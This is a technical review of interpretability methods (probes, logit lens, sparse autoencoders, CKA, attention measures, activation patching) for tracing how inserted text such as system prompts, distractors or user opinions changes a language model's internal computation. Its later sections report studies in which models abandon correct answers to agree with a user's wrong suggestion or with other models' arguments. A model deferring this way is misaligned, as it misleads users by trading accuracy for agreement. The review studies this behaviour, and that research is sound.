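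A probe can also find information at a layer where that information has little effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) studied dialogues in which Llama-3.3-70B could infer its partner's expertise only from the partner's style. Probes identified one of four levels of expertise with 79% accuracy at layer 8 but were near chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then added the activation difference between an expert and a less expert partner at various layers. At layer 8 this produced about 1% of the full difference in a readout at the last layer, but at layer 36, where probes could hardly detect expertise, it produced 86%. The evidence comes from 28 synthetic conversations, and the final readout was a probe, but a comparison of the final activations without any probe placed the transition to a large effect in the same range of layers.

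The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final steps to a middle layer:

lens probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here norm is the final normalisation, W is the matrix that scores every vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the professor example, a researcher could compute the gap between A and B at each layer to find where the two runs separate. Distances cannot give this information. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) compares a vision-language model's hidden state with several controls and finds it closest to the rotated-image control. In the late layers, though, the lens favoured the text as it was before rotation.

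The logit lens works poorly at layers that do not yet represent words the way the output layer does. Zahedi and colleagues compared it with the Jacobian lens, which first averages over many texts to estimate how a small change at a given layer alters the output. In questions about "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the Jacobian lens ranked the right state among its top five words at the city's name from about layer 7, but the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Both lenses also detected the state at the last token. Replacing the state with another there produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs, compared with 92% at the city's name. The model therefore does not necessarily use a word at a position where a lens can read it.

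### Changes in sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each token. It approximates the residual stream as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, called features, z₁ and z₂ are their strengths (mostly zero), and b is a constant. The change in feature f is its strength in the inserted run minus its strength in the clean run. This gives a list of features that a phrase strengthened or weakened, and researchers can interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

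Nguyen and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma-3-4B and ranked the features by how much their activation increased when a sentence contained a negation. One feature in layer 4 was active mainly on negation words in all four languages. Adding or subtracting its direction alone reversed at least 91% of translations, about as many as the full difference vector. In this case, the ranking identified a feature that could control the output.

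An SAE does not rebuild activations perfectly, and whatever it leaves out appears in no feature. Different SAEs can also find different features in the same activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie along one direction, infinitely many SAEs can rebuild them exactly with different features. For example, the vector (1, 0, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 3, 0) and (0.5, −3, 0), but also of (0.5, 0, 3) and (0.5, 0, −3). No feature in the first pair is close to one in the second, and none points mainly along the original vector. The proof covers an extreme case, but activations with one dominant coordinate come close to it. A change in one feature is more convincing if a second, separately trained SAE shows a similar change.

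### Centred kernel alignment

All the measures so far compare one vector with its counterpart. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets. Put the clean vectors of n tokens in the rows of a matrix X and their counterparts from the inserted run in the rows of Y, then subtract from each column its mean. The common linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries. The same number results from making a table of the dot products between every two tokens in each run and taking the cosine between the two tables. A value of 1 means that the tokens have kept the same relations to one another, up to an overall scale. X and Y may have different numbers of columns, so CKA can compare different models as well as different runs.

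CKA is insensitive to several kinds of change. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that rotating all the vectors together leaves CKA near 1, however far the cosine falls. CKA also subtracts the column means, which removes anything the phrase adds equally to every token. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Adding (0, 0, 2) to all three leaves CKA at exactly 1, but adding it only to the last lowers CKA to about 0.91. Nguyen and colleagues reversed translations by adding one vector to every token of a source sentence. At the layer where they added it, CKA over those tokens would have been exactly 1.

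One outlying token can keep CKA close to 1 even when the change is uneven. If we add a fourth token with the vector (0, 100, 0) in both runs, the change that lowered CKA to 0.91 with three tokens leaves it above 0.999999.

Standard CKA also overstates similarity when there are few tokens. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed that it approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more coordinates than samples. For two random sets with P coordinates each and n samples, the expected value is about P/(P + n + 1). If each token is a sample, 4,096 coordinates and 20 tokens give 0.995, and the value stays above 0.95 until there are more than 200 tokens. A debiased version of CKA correctly gave values around zero for random data. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from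 Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that the bias grows with the number of independent directions along which the data vary. Real activations vary along fewer such directions than random data, so the bias is probably smaller in practice.

A low CKA can also mislead. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

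### Twenty instruction preambles

The largest use of CKA on inserted text so far concerns system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 queries, without a preamble and with each of 20 preambles, four in each of five categories. They counted a layer as changed if its CKA with the run without a preamble, averaged over the queries, was below 0.95. A preamble's "penetration" is the share of layers it changed. The averages below cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

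| Category | Example | Penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% ± 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% ± 14.2 |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% ± 24.5 |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% ± 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% ± 9.7 |

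Among the personas, the Shakespearean actor reached 61.2% and the kindergarten teacher 36.2%. Usama and Chang attribute the difference to how far each style is from the model's usual one. Models differed even more than preambles, from 3.6% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% for OLMo-2-7B. One of the four minimal preambles was an empty string, which probably lowers that category's average a little.

Usama and Chang also trained probes to identify a preamble's category from the difference vector. In the 14 smaller models, accuracy was above 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing. They conclude that the models encode the category at every layer but restructure their computation only in some. This accuracy may partly reflect memorisation, since they describe cross-validation over 1,900 examples but do not mention holding out whole preambles. A probe trained on "You are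 an AI." with 80 queries could correctly classify the same sentence with 20 others without learning what minimal preambles have in common.

Low penetration is weak evidence that the model made little use of the instruction. A preamble that adds nearly the same vector to every token would be easy for a probe to detect and would leave CKA close to 1, but the negation experiments show that this kind of shift can reverse what a model writes. A preamble can therefore have a strong influence even when probe accuracy and CKA are both high.

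Some of the high CKA values may also come from how the study applied the measure. Usama and Chang computed CKA separately over each query's tokens, and they give the standard formula without the correction for small samples. They do not explain how they matched tokens when the preambles had different lengths. Outlying tokens could account for part of the gap between model families. The six Qwen-2.5 models had penetrations of 3.6 to 20.1%, while the three models in the LLaMA family had 35.7 to 64.2%. Li and Subramani found activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B roughly 200 times as large as in Llama-3-8B. If the compared tokens included one with such an activation, CKA would have stayed high regardless of the other tokens. Recomputing CKA without the outlying tokens would test this possibility.

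Numerical noise is not a serious concern. When both sets of activations came from the same preamble, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold of 0.95 is about 16 standard deviations away, or (0.997 − 0.95)/0.003. Usama and Chang claim about 300, which does not follow from their figures, but 16 is ample. The ranking of the models also hardly changed for thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99. The percentages are less reliable. OLMo-2-7B's penetration rose from 54.5% at a threshold of 0.90 to 81.8% at 0.99. The 14 smaller models average 33% overall, but 27% across the five equally large categories. These averages should agree if both cover the same 20 preambles, so the study must have calculated them differently.

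Usama and Chang tried to rule out length as the explanation by correlating token count with penetration, and found a rank correlation of 0.400 (p = 0.505). That p-value fits five data points, so the check appears to use category averages instead of the 20 preambles. With five points, only a perfect ranking would be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. The averages are better evidence against length, because safety preambles were slightly longer than personas (15.0 tokens against 13.8) but penetrated far less. Neutral preambles of several lengths would have been a more direct control.

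The study links penetration to behaviour mainly through a rank correlation of 0.761 between penetration and change in output. Usama and Chang measured change in output as how much each model's replies under the 20 preambles differed from one another, using ROUGE-L, which scores the words that two texts share in the same order. Each of the 17 data points is one model, so the correlation shows that models with higher penetration also vary their replies more, but not that phrases with higher penetration change a given model's reply more, which a researcher comparing phrases would need to know. Six of the points are Qwen-2.5 models with low penetration, so differences between model families may account for much of the relationship. The p-value for the smaller models (0.009, for a correlation of 0.745) is consistent with 11 data points, whereas the stated 14 would give about 0.002.

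On ten coding queries, Usama and Chang swapped in activations from the run without a preamble at the five layers with the lowest CKA, and did the same at the five layers with the highest CKA. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the low-CKA layers had the larger effect on how much of the reply looked like code. This is better evidence that the changed layers matter, but the effect could also be larger because replacing activations that differ more disturbs the model more. A random change of the same size, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, would have separated the two explanations.

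The results also depend on the choice of CKA. Across the study's comparisons, CKA correlated at only 0.03 with the cosine between the flattened activation matrices, so a study of the same preambles using cosine could have ranked the changes quite differently. CKA correlated at 0.99 with Procrustes distance, which Usama and Chang offer as confirmation. But Procrustes distance allows for a rotation before comparing the two sets, so, like CKA, it misses any change that only rotates the activations.

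## How is the change in attention measured?

The residual-stream measures show that a later token's activations have changed, but not which earlier tokens the change came from. Only attention moves information between positions, so attention weights are the natural place to look. For one head in one layer, the attention share that position i gives to the phrase is

share(i) = α(i, p₁) + α(i, p₂) + … + α(i, pₘ)

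where α(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and p₁ to pₘ are the positions of the phrase's m tokens. Averaging over the later tokens gives one number per head, so a model with 48 layers of 40 heads has 1,920 of them for each phrase.

The clean run doesn't contain the phrase, so it has no share to subtract. A researcher can instead compare the phrase's share with that of a control phrase of the same length in the same place, or with the share it would receive if the head spread its attention evenly. For a phrase of m tokens, this even share is m/i at position i, which can attend to i tokens. If a ten-token phrase receives 3% of the attention, that is well below its even share of 10% at position 100 but three times its even share of 1% at position 1,000. Dividing the share by m alone gives the average weight per token, which doesn't account for the tendency of weights to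 shrink as the text grows.

### Dilution

Suppose a head attends to ten tokens that all have the same score, so each has a weight of 0.10. Inserting a five-token phrase with that same score leaves fifteen equal weights of 0.067. The phrase now receives 33% of the attention, and every original token has lost a third of its weight, even though all the scores are equal. The last column of the table shows what happens if each phrase token scores 2 higher than the original tokens, which makes its weight e² ≈ 7.4 times theirs.

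| | No phrase | Phrase, equal scores | Phrase scores 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each original token | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| Weight of each phrase token | none | 0.067 | 0.157 |
| Share of the phrase | none | 33% | 79% |
| Share divided by even share | none | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The weights on the original tokens need a correction too. If the phrase receives a share s of the attention and the original tokens' scores stay the same, each of their weights is multiplied by 1 − s. Dividing by 1 − s restores the weight of 0.10 in both columns. Any remaining difference from the clean run comes from changed scores, which means the phrase has altered how the head divides its attention among the original tokens. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which studies how four models combine evidence from sequences of letters, normalises attention over the original letters in a similar way.

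How much a phrase dilutes attention depends on its relevance as well as its length. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the context length fixed and replaced filler or random passages with "hard" distractors, which are passages on the question's topic that do not contain the answer. In their analysis, when distractors dominate the context, the attention on the passage with the answer falls in proportion to

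1 / (1 + p × (e^g − 1))

where p is the proportion of hard distractors and g is how much higher they score than the passages they replace. For g = 4, replacing the first 10% of the distractors cuts that attention to about 16% of its initial value, and replacing all of them cuts it to about 2%. Accuracy also fell fastest at the start. With filler as the alternative and 128,000 tokens of context, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suffered 58% of its total loss on one set of questions within the first 10%. A neutral filler phrase therefore controls for the dilution caused by length but not for the extra dilution caused by a phrase that resembles the question.

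Averaging over all heads can hide these changes. Heads specialise, as *Counting on Thinking* points out, so an overall average mixes attention to the text of interest with attention that serves other purposes. The study kept only the small set of heads that accounted for most of the attention to the letters. It chose them on separate conversations, because a head picked for its high attention on some examples will tend to show high attention when measured on those same examples. An experiment on the professor's sentence also needs separate questions for picking heads and for measuring them.

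### Resampling around a sentence

An attention share does not show whether the phrase had any influence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore compared attention with two measures of influence in *Thought Anchors*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, which gave 20 traces averaging 144 sentences. The model wrote all these sentences itself, but the same measures can be applied to an inserted sentence.

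Earlier work often stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. That method undervalues an early sentence whose effect depends on a calculation the model has yet to write. Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish instead. To score a sentence S, they generated 100 continuations from the point just after S, and another 100 from the point just before it, where the model had to write some other sentence T in its place. They then discarded the continuations in which T meant nearly the same as S, judged by whether the cosine similarity of the two sentences in a separate embedding model reached 0.8. The counterfactual importance of S is

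importance(S) = KL( answers without S, given that T differs from S ‖ answers with S )

Suppose that 40 of the 100 continuations with S end in answer A and 60 end in B. Without S, the model writes a sentence with a different meaning in 60 of 100 continuations, and 42 of those 60 end in A. The importance of S is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18 nats. In the other 40 continuations, the model writes S again in other words, and 16 of them end in A, the same rate as with S. Including them would lower the result to 0.07 nats, so the filter excludes them. The filter matters less for a phrase such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", which a model would rarely write unprompted.

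The filter leaves little data for a sentence with few different replacements, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unstable with fewer than about ten such replacements. The formula also gives infinity if a rare answer occurs without S but never with it, so the researcher has to smooth the counts.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than sentences that carried out calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its expected accuracy was falling until the fourteenth sentence, in which it proposed converting the number to decimal. Accuracy then rose sharply, and the model later reached the correct answer of 19. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this turning point,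 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

Counterfactual importance measures how a sentence changes the distribution of answers from that point on, which is the relevant quantity for an inserted phrase. A high score is a poor guide to whether the sentence was necessary, because the model may have been able to reach the same result another way. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing a truncated chain of thought with starting over on the same total number of tokens. It found points in the reasoning whose value a fresh start could not reproduce in only 1 of 178 cells of its experiment.

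Resampling can also measure the effect of one sentence, S, on a later one. Bogdan and colleagues computed how often the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared in continuations with S, and subtracted how often it appeared in those without S. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. They compared the table of these effects, covering every pair of sentences in a trace, with attention.

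### Receiver heads

The attention-based measure starts by averaging each head's weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which turns a token-by-token table into a sentence-by-sentence one. Bogdan and colleagues then averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later, giving each head a profile with one value per sentence. They used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, to distinguish profiles with a few tall spikes from nearly flat ones. The heads with the highest kurtosis are the receiver heads, and a sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from them.

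Heads with high kurtosis on one half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67 across heads. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their profiles. But randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

Disabling receiver heads lowered accuracy more than disabling other heads in the same layers, but the difference was clear only when many heads were disabled. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Disabling 256 of its 1,920 heads lowered accuracy to 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for other heads, a difference well within the uncertainty. Disabling 512 lowered it to 27.7% and 37.3%, respectively (p = 0.02). This is modest evidence that receiver heads matter more than average,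 but it doesn't show that the sentences they attend to matter more.

A sentence's position also affects its score in two opposing ways. Later sentences share attention with more earlier text, which lowers their scores. They are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores because heads attend more to recent text. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Their exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidated the findings, and they made no correction beyond leaving out the nearest sentences. A simple remedy for inserted phrases is to compare different phrases at the same place in the same text.

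Position may also explain why different models produce similar rankings. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-3B read the same 128 mathematical reasoning traces, and used each model's own receiver heads to score every sentence. The rankings already correlated at 0.70 before Llama had trained on any of the DeepSeek model's traces, and training raised this to 0.78. Both models read the same sentences in the same order, so shared positional effects could account for part of the agreement.

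### Suppressing attention to a sentence

The remaining measure changes attention directly. Bogdan and colleagues stopped every later token from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, while the model read the rest of the original trace. At each later token, they computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They averaged the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence to estimate how strongly it depended on the blocked one. Because the text stays fixed, this method measures the blocked sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling measures the total effect.

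In the problem about binary digits, the largest values connected the three sentences where the model questioned its first answer of 20, arrived at 19, and explained the discrepancy. These links are plausible to a reader of the trace, but one case chosen for illustration can't show how often the method finds the right links.

Blocking every later token from attending to the sentence keeps its information from reaching the rest of the text, even through the tokens in between. The sentence still takes up position numbers, so later tokens keep their shifted positions. For an inserted phrase, apart from rounding error, the result should match a run on the text without the phrase but with m position numbers skipped. Comparing the blocked run with the inserted run therefore measures the effect of the phrase's content without the effect of the shift.

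Blocking a sentence may leave later sentences that refer to a result the model can no longer see. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that this is outside the range of inputs the model normally handles, so part of the measured effect could be a reaction to the unusual input. The method may also understate a sentence's effect if a later sentence repeats it. If the model has already written "the professor chose (B)", blocking the professor's original sentence removes little information, and the measured effect will be small even if the original sentence caused the model to write the repetition.

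*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises two further objections. The KL divergence compares whole distributions of possible tokens at the position of a later sentence, so it does not measure the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote. Blocking could move probability among words the model never used. The method also blocks one sentence at a time. If two sentences contain the same fact, blocking either one alone may have little effect, though blocking both would have a large one. An inserted hint that repeats something already in the prompt would raise the same problem.

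### How well the three measures agree

The table below gives the average Spearman correlation between measures within a trace. Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of raw values. The last column converts the correlation into the chance that two measures put a randomly chosen pair in the same order, assuming the scores are related roughly as in a joint normal distribution. Unrelated measures would agree on 50% of pairs.

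| Comparison | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 57% |
| Suppression and resampling, all sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 57% |
| Suppression and resampling, nearby sentences | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 62% |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 56% |

The correlation between receiver heads and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, and the correlation between suppression and resampling was positive in 19. The relationship is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. A researcher who used receiver-head scores to decide which of two sentences had more influence on the later text would do only slightly better than by guessing. Bogdan and colleagues call the correlation of 0.22 "nominally weak/moderate" and recommend the scores mainly because they take little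 computation.

They consider the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. Both reasons are plausible. The correlation is higher for sentences fewer than five places apart, where indirect effects through other sentences have less room to build up. The standard error with 100 continuations on each side can be about 7 percentage points, while some of the effects they list are only 6 to 12 points. This much noise would lower the correlation even if the two methods measured exactly the same thing. Repeating the resampling and correlating the two sets of results would show how much agreement is possible.

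The four correlations compare effects on later sentences, not on the final answer. A sentence can change much of the wording that follows without changing the model's conclusion, so the correlations don't show how well attention would predict whether an inserted phrase changes the answer.

### Attention to distracting text

Two studies measured attention after adding irrelevant material to a prompt. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added. In one problem, the reader has a cat and a dog, and the added sentence gives a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. The model gave the added text far more attention when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Lee and colleagues conclude that models often rely on distractors.

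The comparison is correlational, because it sorts examples by outcome and does not change the attention to see whether the outcome changes. Some distractors may resemble the question more closely, and that similarity may cause both the attention and the error. This is plausible because Lee and colleagues found in other tests that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question. The error could also come first. A model that has started to calculate with the animals' weights will attend to the sentence containing them while it writes, so the mistake may cause the high attention. According to the study, a model may also need to attend to irrelevant text in order to dismiss it. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same problem would control for differences between problems, but only an intervention on attention could show whether the attention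 causes the errors or results from them.

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) measured dilution in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reads images as well as text. They added one to four irrelevant sentences to mathematics questions and let the model reason. They then fed each completed reasoning trace back to the model and recorded how much attention the trace's tokens gave to the whole prompt, averaged over all layers and heads.

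| Added sentences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt | 8.79% | 7.97% | 7.38% | 7.33% | 7.45% |
| Even share | 4.25% | 4.24% | 4.66% | 5.37% | 6.12% |
| Ratio | 2.07 | 1.88 | 1.58 | 1.37 | 1.22 |

The prompt became longer but received less attention. The original question is only part of that longer prompt, so its share must have fallen by at least 15%, from 8.79% to no more than 7.45%. The ratio may have fallen because the question received less attention per token, or because the added sentences received less per token than the question and lowered the prompt's average. Reporting the question and the added sentences separately would show which explanation is right.

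Attention shifted from the prompt to the model's own reasoning, which received 91.7% of it with four added distractor sentences. Sentences mentioning the distractors made up 22.8% of the words in that reasoning with one distractor and 35.7% with four. A researcher who measured only attention to the inserted text would miss the distractors' influence on later tokens that attended to the model's own sentences about them.

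### Attention weights as explanations

A common objection to all these measurements is that attention weights do not explain what a model does. A head uses the weights to average value vectors, so a token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. A phrase with a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.20. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects for this. However, two long vectors can still cancel if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may not use the head's output. High weights can also fall on uninformative words. *When RAG Hurts* (2026) examined the three retrieved-text tokens with the highest attention in models that read images and text, and found mostly function words, digits and irrelevant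 terms.

Information can also reach the answer position indirectly, through other tokens, and the attention weights at that position don't show this. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested questions that a model answered correctly until the experimenters added irrelevant images. Blocking attention from the answer position to the images corrected only 3% of the errors. Blocking attention from the text tokens to the images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47%, close to the 56% corrected by blocking every connection to the images. Most of the damage therefore came through the text tokens, including the question, which had picked up information from the images before the answer position attended to them.

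Experiments that block attention address part of the objection, because they test whether a connection matters instead of inferring it from a weight. Bae and colleagues took completed reasoning traces and stopped the answer tokens from attending to words about the distracting objects. Accuracy improved, and it fell when they blocked words about the correct object instead, so the answer depended on information from those words. But they blocked only direct attention from the answer, and they point out that other tokens may already have absorbed the same information. Finding no change in accuracy would therefore have been weak evidence that the words were unimportant.

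This supports intervening on attention more than it supports reading the weights. Suppression can show that a sentence influenced later predictions even if every head gave it a low weight. Suppression and receiver-head scores had a correlation of 0.19, so the weights would often have pointed to other sentences. Blocking all heads at once does not show which of them carried the influence, and finding out requires patching single heads. An attention map is most useful for choosing which connections to block first, and it should cover the tokens between the phrase and the answer as well as the answer position. In the experiment with irrelevant images, a map of the answer position alone would have led researchers to the connection whose removal repaired 3% of the errors.

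## Which internal changes cause the altered output?

Thousands of activations can differ between runs with and without the inserted phrase, and most of those differences may have no influence on the answer. Activation patching tests whether a chosen activation affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on both texts, saves the activations, and then reruns one text with an activation replaced by its counterpart from the other run. The model's later computations use the replacement. If the answer changes, that activation affected it.

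### Patching in two directions

Copying a clean activation into the inserted run tests whether the phrase's effect depends on the change in that activation. The restoration score is the fraction of the effect that the patch removes:

R = (patched − inserted) / (clean − inserted)

Each term in R is usually an answer gap. If the gap is 2.0 nats in the clean run, −1.0 in the inserted run and 1.1 after the patch, then R = (1.1 + 1.0)/(2.0 + 1.0) = 0.7, so the patch removes 70% of the insertion's effect.

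Copying an activation from the inserted run into the clean run tests whether that change alone is enough to produce the effect. The corresponding score is (clean − patched)/(clean − inserted). Copying in the other direction, from the clean run into the inserted run, can give a completely different result, for example when a phrase acts through two attention heads and the researcher patches only one.

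| | Effect removed from the inserted run | Effect produced in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head alone flips the answer | 0 | 1 |
| The answer flips only if both heads change | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, restoring one head has no effect because the other head still carries the opinion. A researcher who patched activations only from the clean run into the inserted run would wrongly conclude that neither head mattered.

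Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. Suppose a phrase lowers the gap by 4.0 nats through one head and raises it by 1.0 through another, taking it from 2.0 to −1.0. Restoring the first head gives a gap of 3.0 and a score of 1.33. Restoring the second gives −2.0 and a score of −0.33. A score above 1 often means that the patch removed the phrase's influence but left in place an opposing part of the model's response. It can also come from a small denominator. A patch that moves the gap by 0.3 nats scores 0.1 if the phrase moved the gap by 3 nats, but scores 3 if the phrase moved it by 0.1 nats.

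Head knockout removes a head's output, typically by setting it to zero, while patching replaces it. Chen and colleagues explain why the two methods can rank heads differently. Their paired runs differ only in the user's opinion, so patching changes only the part of a head's output that varies with that opinion. Knockout also removes everything else the head does, which may cause a loss of accuracy. Knockout is still the better test of a possible repair because it needs no clean run.

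Many studies patch the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. R is always 0 before the first layer, because the last token has the same vector in both runs, and always 1 after the last layer, because the vector at that position determines the prediction. The useful result is where R rises between these points. A patch at layer 18 removes the information about the phrase that has reached the last position by then, but later layers can still copy more from other positions. An R of 0.9 at layer 18 therefore means that roughly 90% of the effect had already reached the last position.

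### Patching at the layer of greatest divergence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a wrong opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions. Seven models of similar size agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. To find out where the change arises in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they applied the logit lens at every layer and gave each option x the score

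score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

where the logits are those of the four answer letters. The scores for the correct and suggested options separated from their clean values around layers 16 to 19. KL divergence between the two runs' lens distributions rose later, and one passage of the study places its peak near layer 23. Wang and colleagues infer that a shift in preference comes first and a deeper change in representation follows.

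The delay could simply reflect how the two measures work. Logits of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give the highest option a score of 1 and the lowest a score of 0, although all four are almost equally probable. KL divergence would stay near zero until such differences grew, even if nothing new happened in the later layers.

They then patched at the layer with the greatest KL divergence, which they report at this point in the paper as layer 32 in Llama. Copying the clean activation into the inserted run reduced agreement with the wrong opinion by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement in the clean run to 47%. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so they patched the last one, which is nearly the same as swapping the two outputs. The result confirms that the opinion changed the output but gives little evidence of where the change began.

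The study also found that a user's claimed expertise altered agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, and concluded that models do not encode expertise. Its evidence is a projection of layer-32 activations onto their main directions of variation. The beginner, intermediate and advanced prompts lay close together in this projection, while prompts with no stated expertise pointed the opposite way, with cosines between −0.955 and −0.998. But this kind of projection normally subtracts the overall mean first, so if three of four equally large groups lie together, the fourth has to point away from them. The cosines therefore show that describing the user changes the activations, but they don't show that the model ignores the level described. Training a probe to tell the three levels apart would be a more direct test.

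### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues patched every layer of the same Llama model and found an effect at much earlier layers. They added a third run to the usual two. If the correct answer is (D) Helium and the user suggests (B) Hydrogen, the third prompt leaves out the opinion and swaps the two labels, so that helium becomes (B). The model's answer also changes from D to B in this run, but because B is now the correct letter. Any internal change that appears only with the opinion is therefore unlikely to be part of ordinary answering.

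Researchers copied the last position's residual stream from the clean run into the run with the opinion and the run with exchanged labels. This began to restore the clean run's answer around layer 12 with the opinion, but only at layer 17 with exchanged labels. They used this difference to distinguish when the opinion reaches the last position from when the model retrieves the answer. At layer 12, the last position already held information that would lead to the wrong answer, but the logit lens could not detect it and still gave each option a probability of about 25%.

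Next they patched each of the model's 1,024 heads separately. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both comparisons, and their effects in the two were strongly correlated (r = 0.85). Some earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Restoring the four strongest of these "opinion heads" reduced agreement with the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5%. Agreement started at 100% because the experiment kept only questions on which the opinion had flipped the answer, about a third of those that Llama otherwise answered reliably. Knocking out a single opinion head raised accuracy on these questions by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on prompts without an opinion by at most 6.

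An opinion head could carry the suggested answer itself or only a reference to it. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, by copying a head's output from the first prompt into the second. Outputs from the late "retrieval heads" made the first question's wrong answer considerably more probable in the second prompt. Outputs from opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. This suggests that opinion heads mostly carry a reference, which later heads resolve by attending to the original prompt.

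When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it or its letter, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before, compared with four of ten when the user only asked "Are you sure?" The heads were therefore not just copying a letter. But in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the opinion was spread across more heads, so the small number found in Llama may not be typical.

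### A unanimous jury

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, used a much longer insertion. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions, each with three other models' arguments for a wrong answer and a closing line saying that all three agreed. The model's answer flipped on 75.75% of the questions, and the average probability of the correct answer fell by 0.764. The table shows how much of that drop a clean patch at the last position recovered.

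| Layer of the patch | Probability recovered | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 14 | 0.289 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.668 | 0.87 |
| 18 or later | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Only about 3% of the effect reached the last position after layer 18. Separate patches showed that the change came from attention. Restoring one layer's attention output recovered 0.230 at layer 14 and 0.547 at layer 17. Restoring an MLP's output had no detectable benefit at any layer from 14 to 18.

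Restoring the attention output at layer 16 made the correct answer less probable, so that output probably opposed the jury's influence to some extent, like the second head in the example of negative scores. Kumarappan and Mujoo instead take the result to mean that layer 16 reinforces the wrong answer, but undoing a harmful contribution should make the correct answer more probable.

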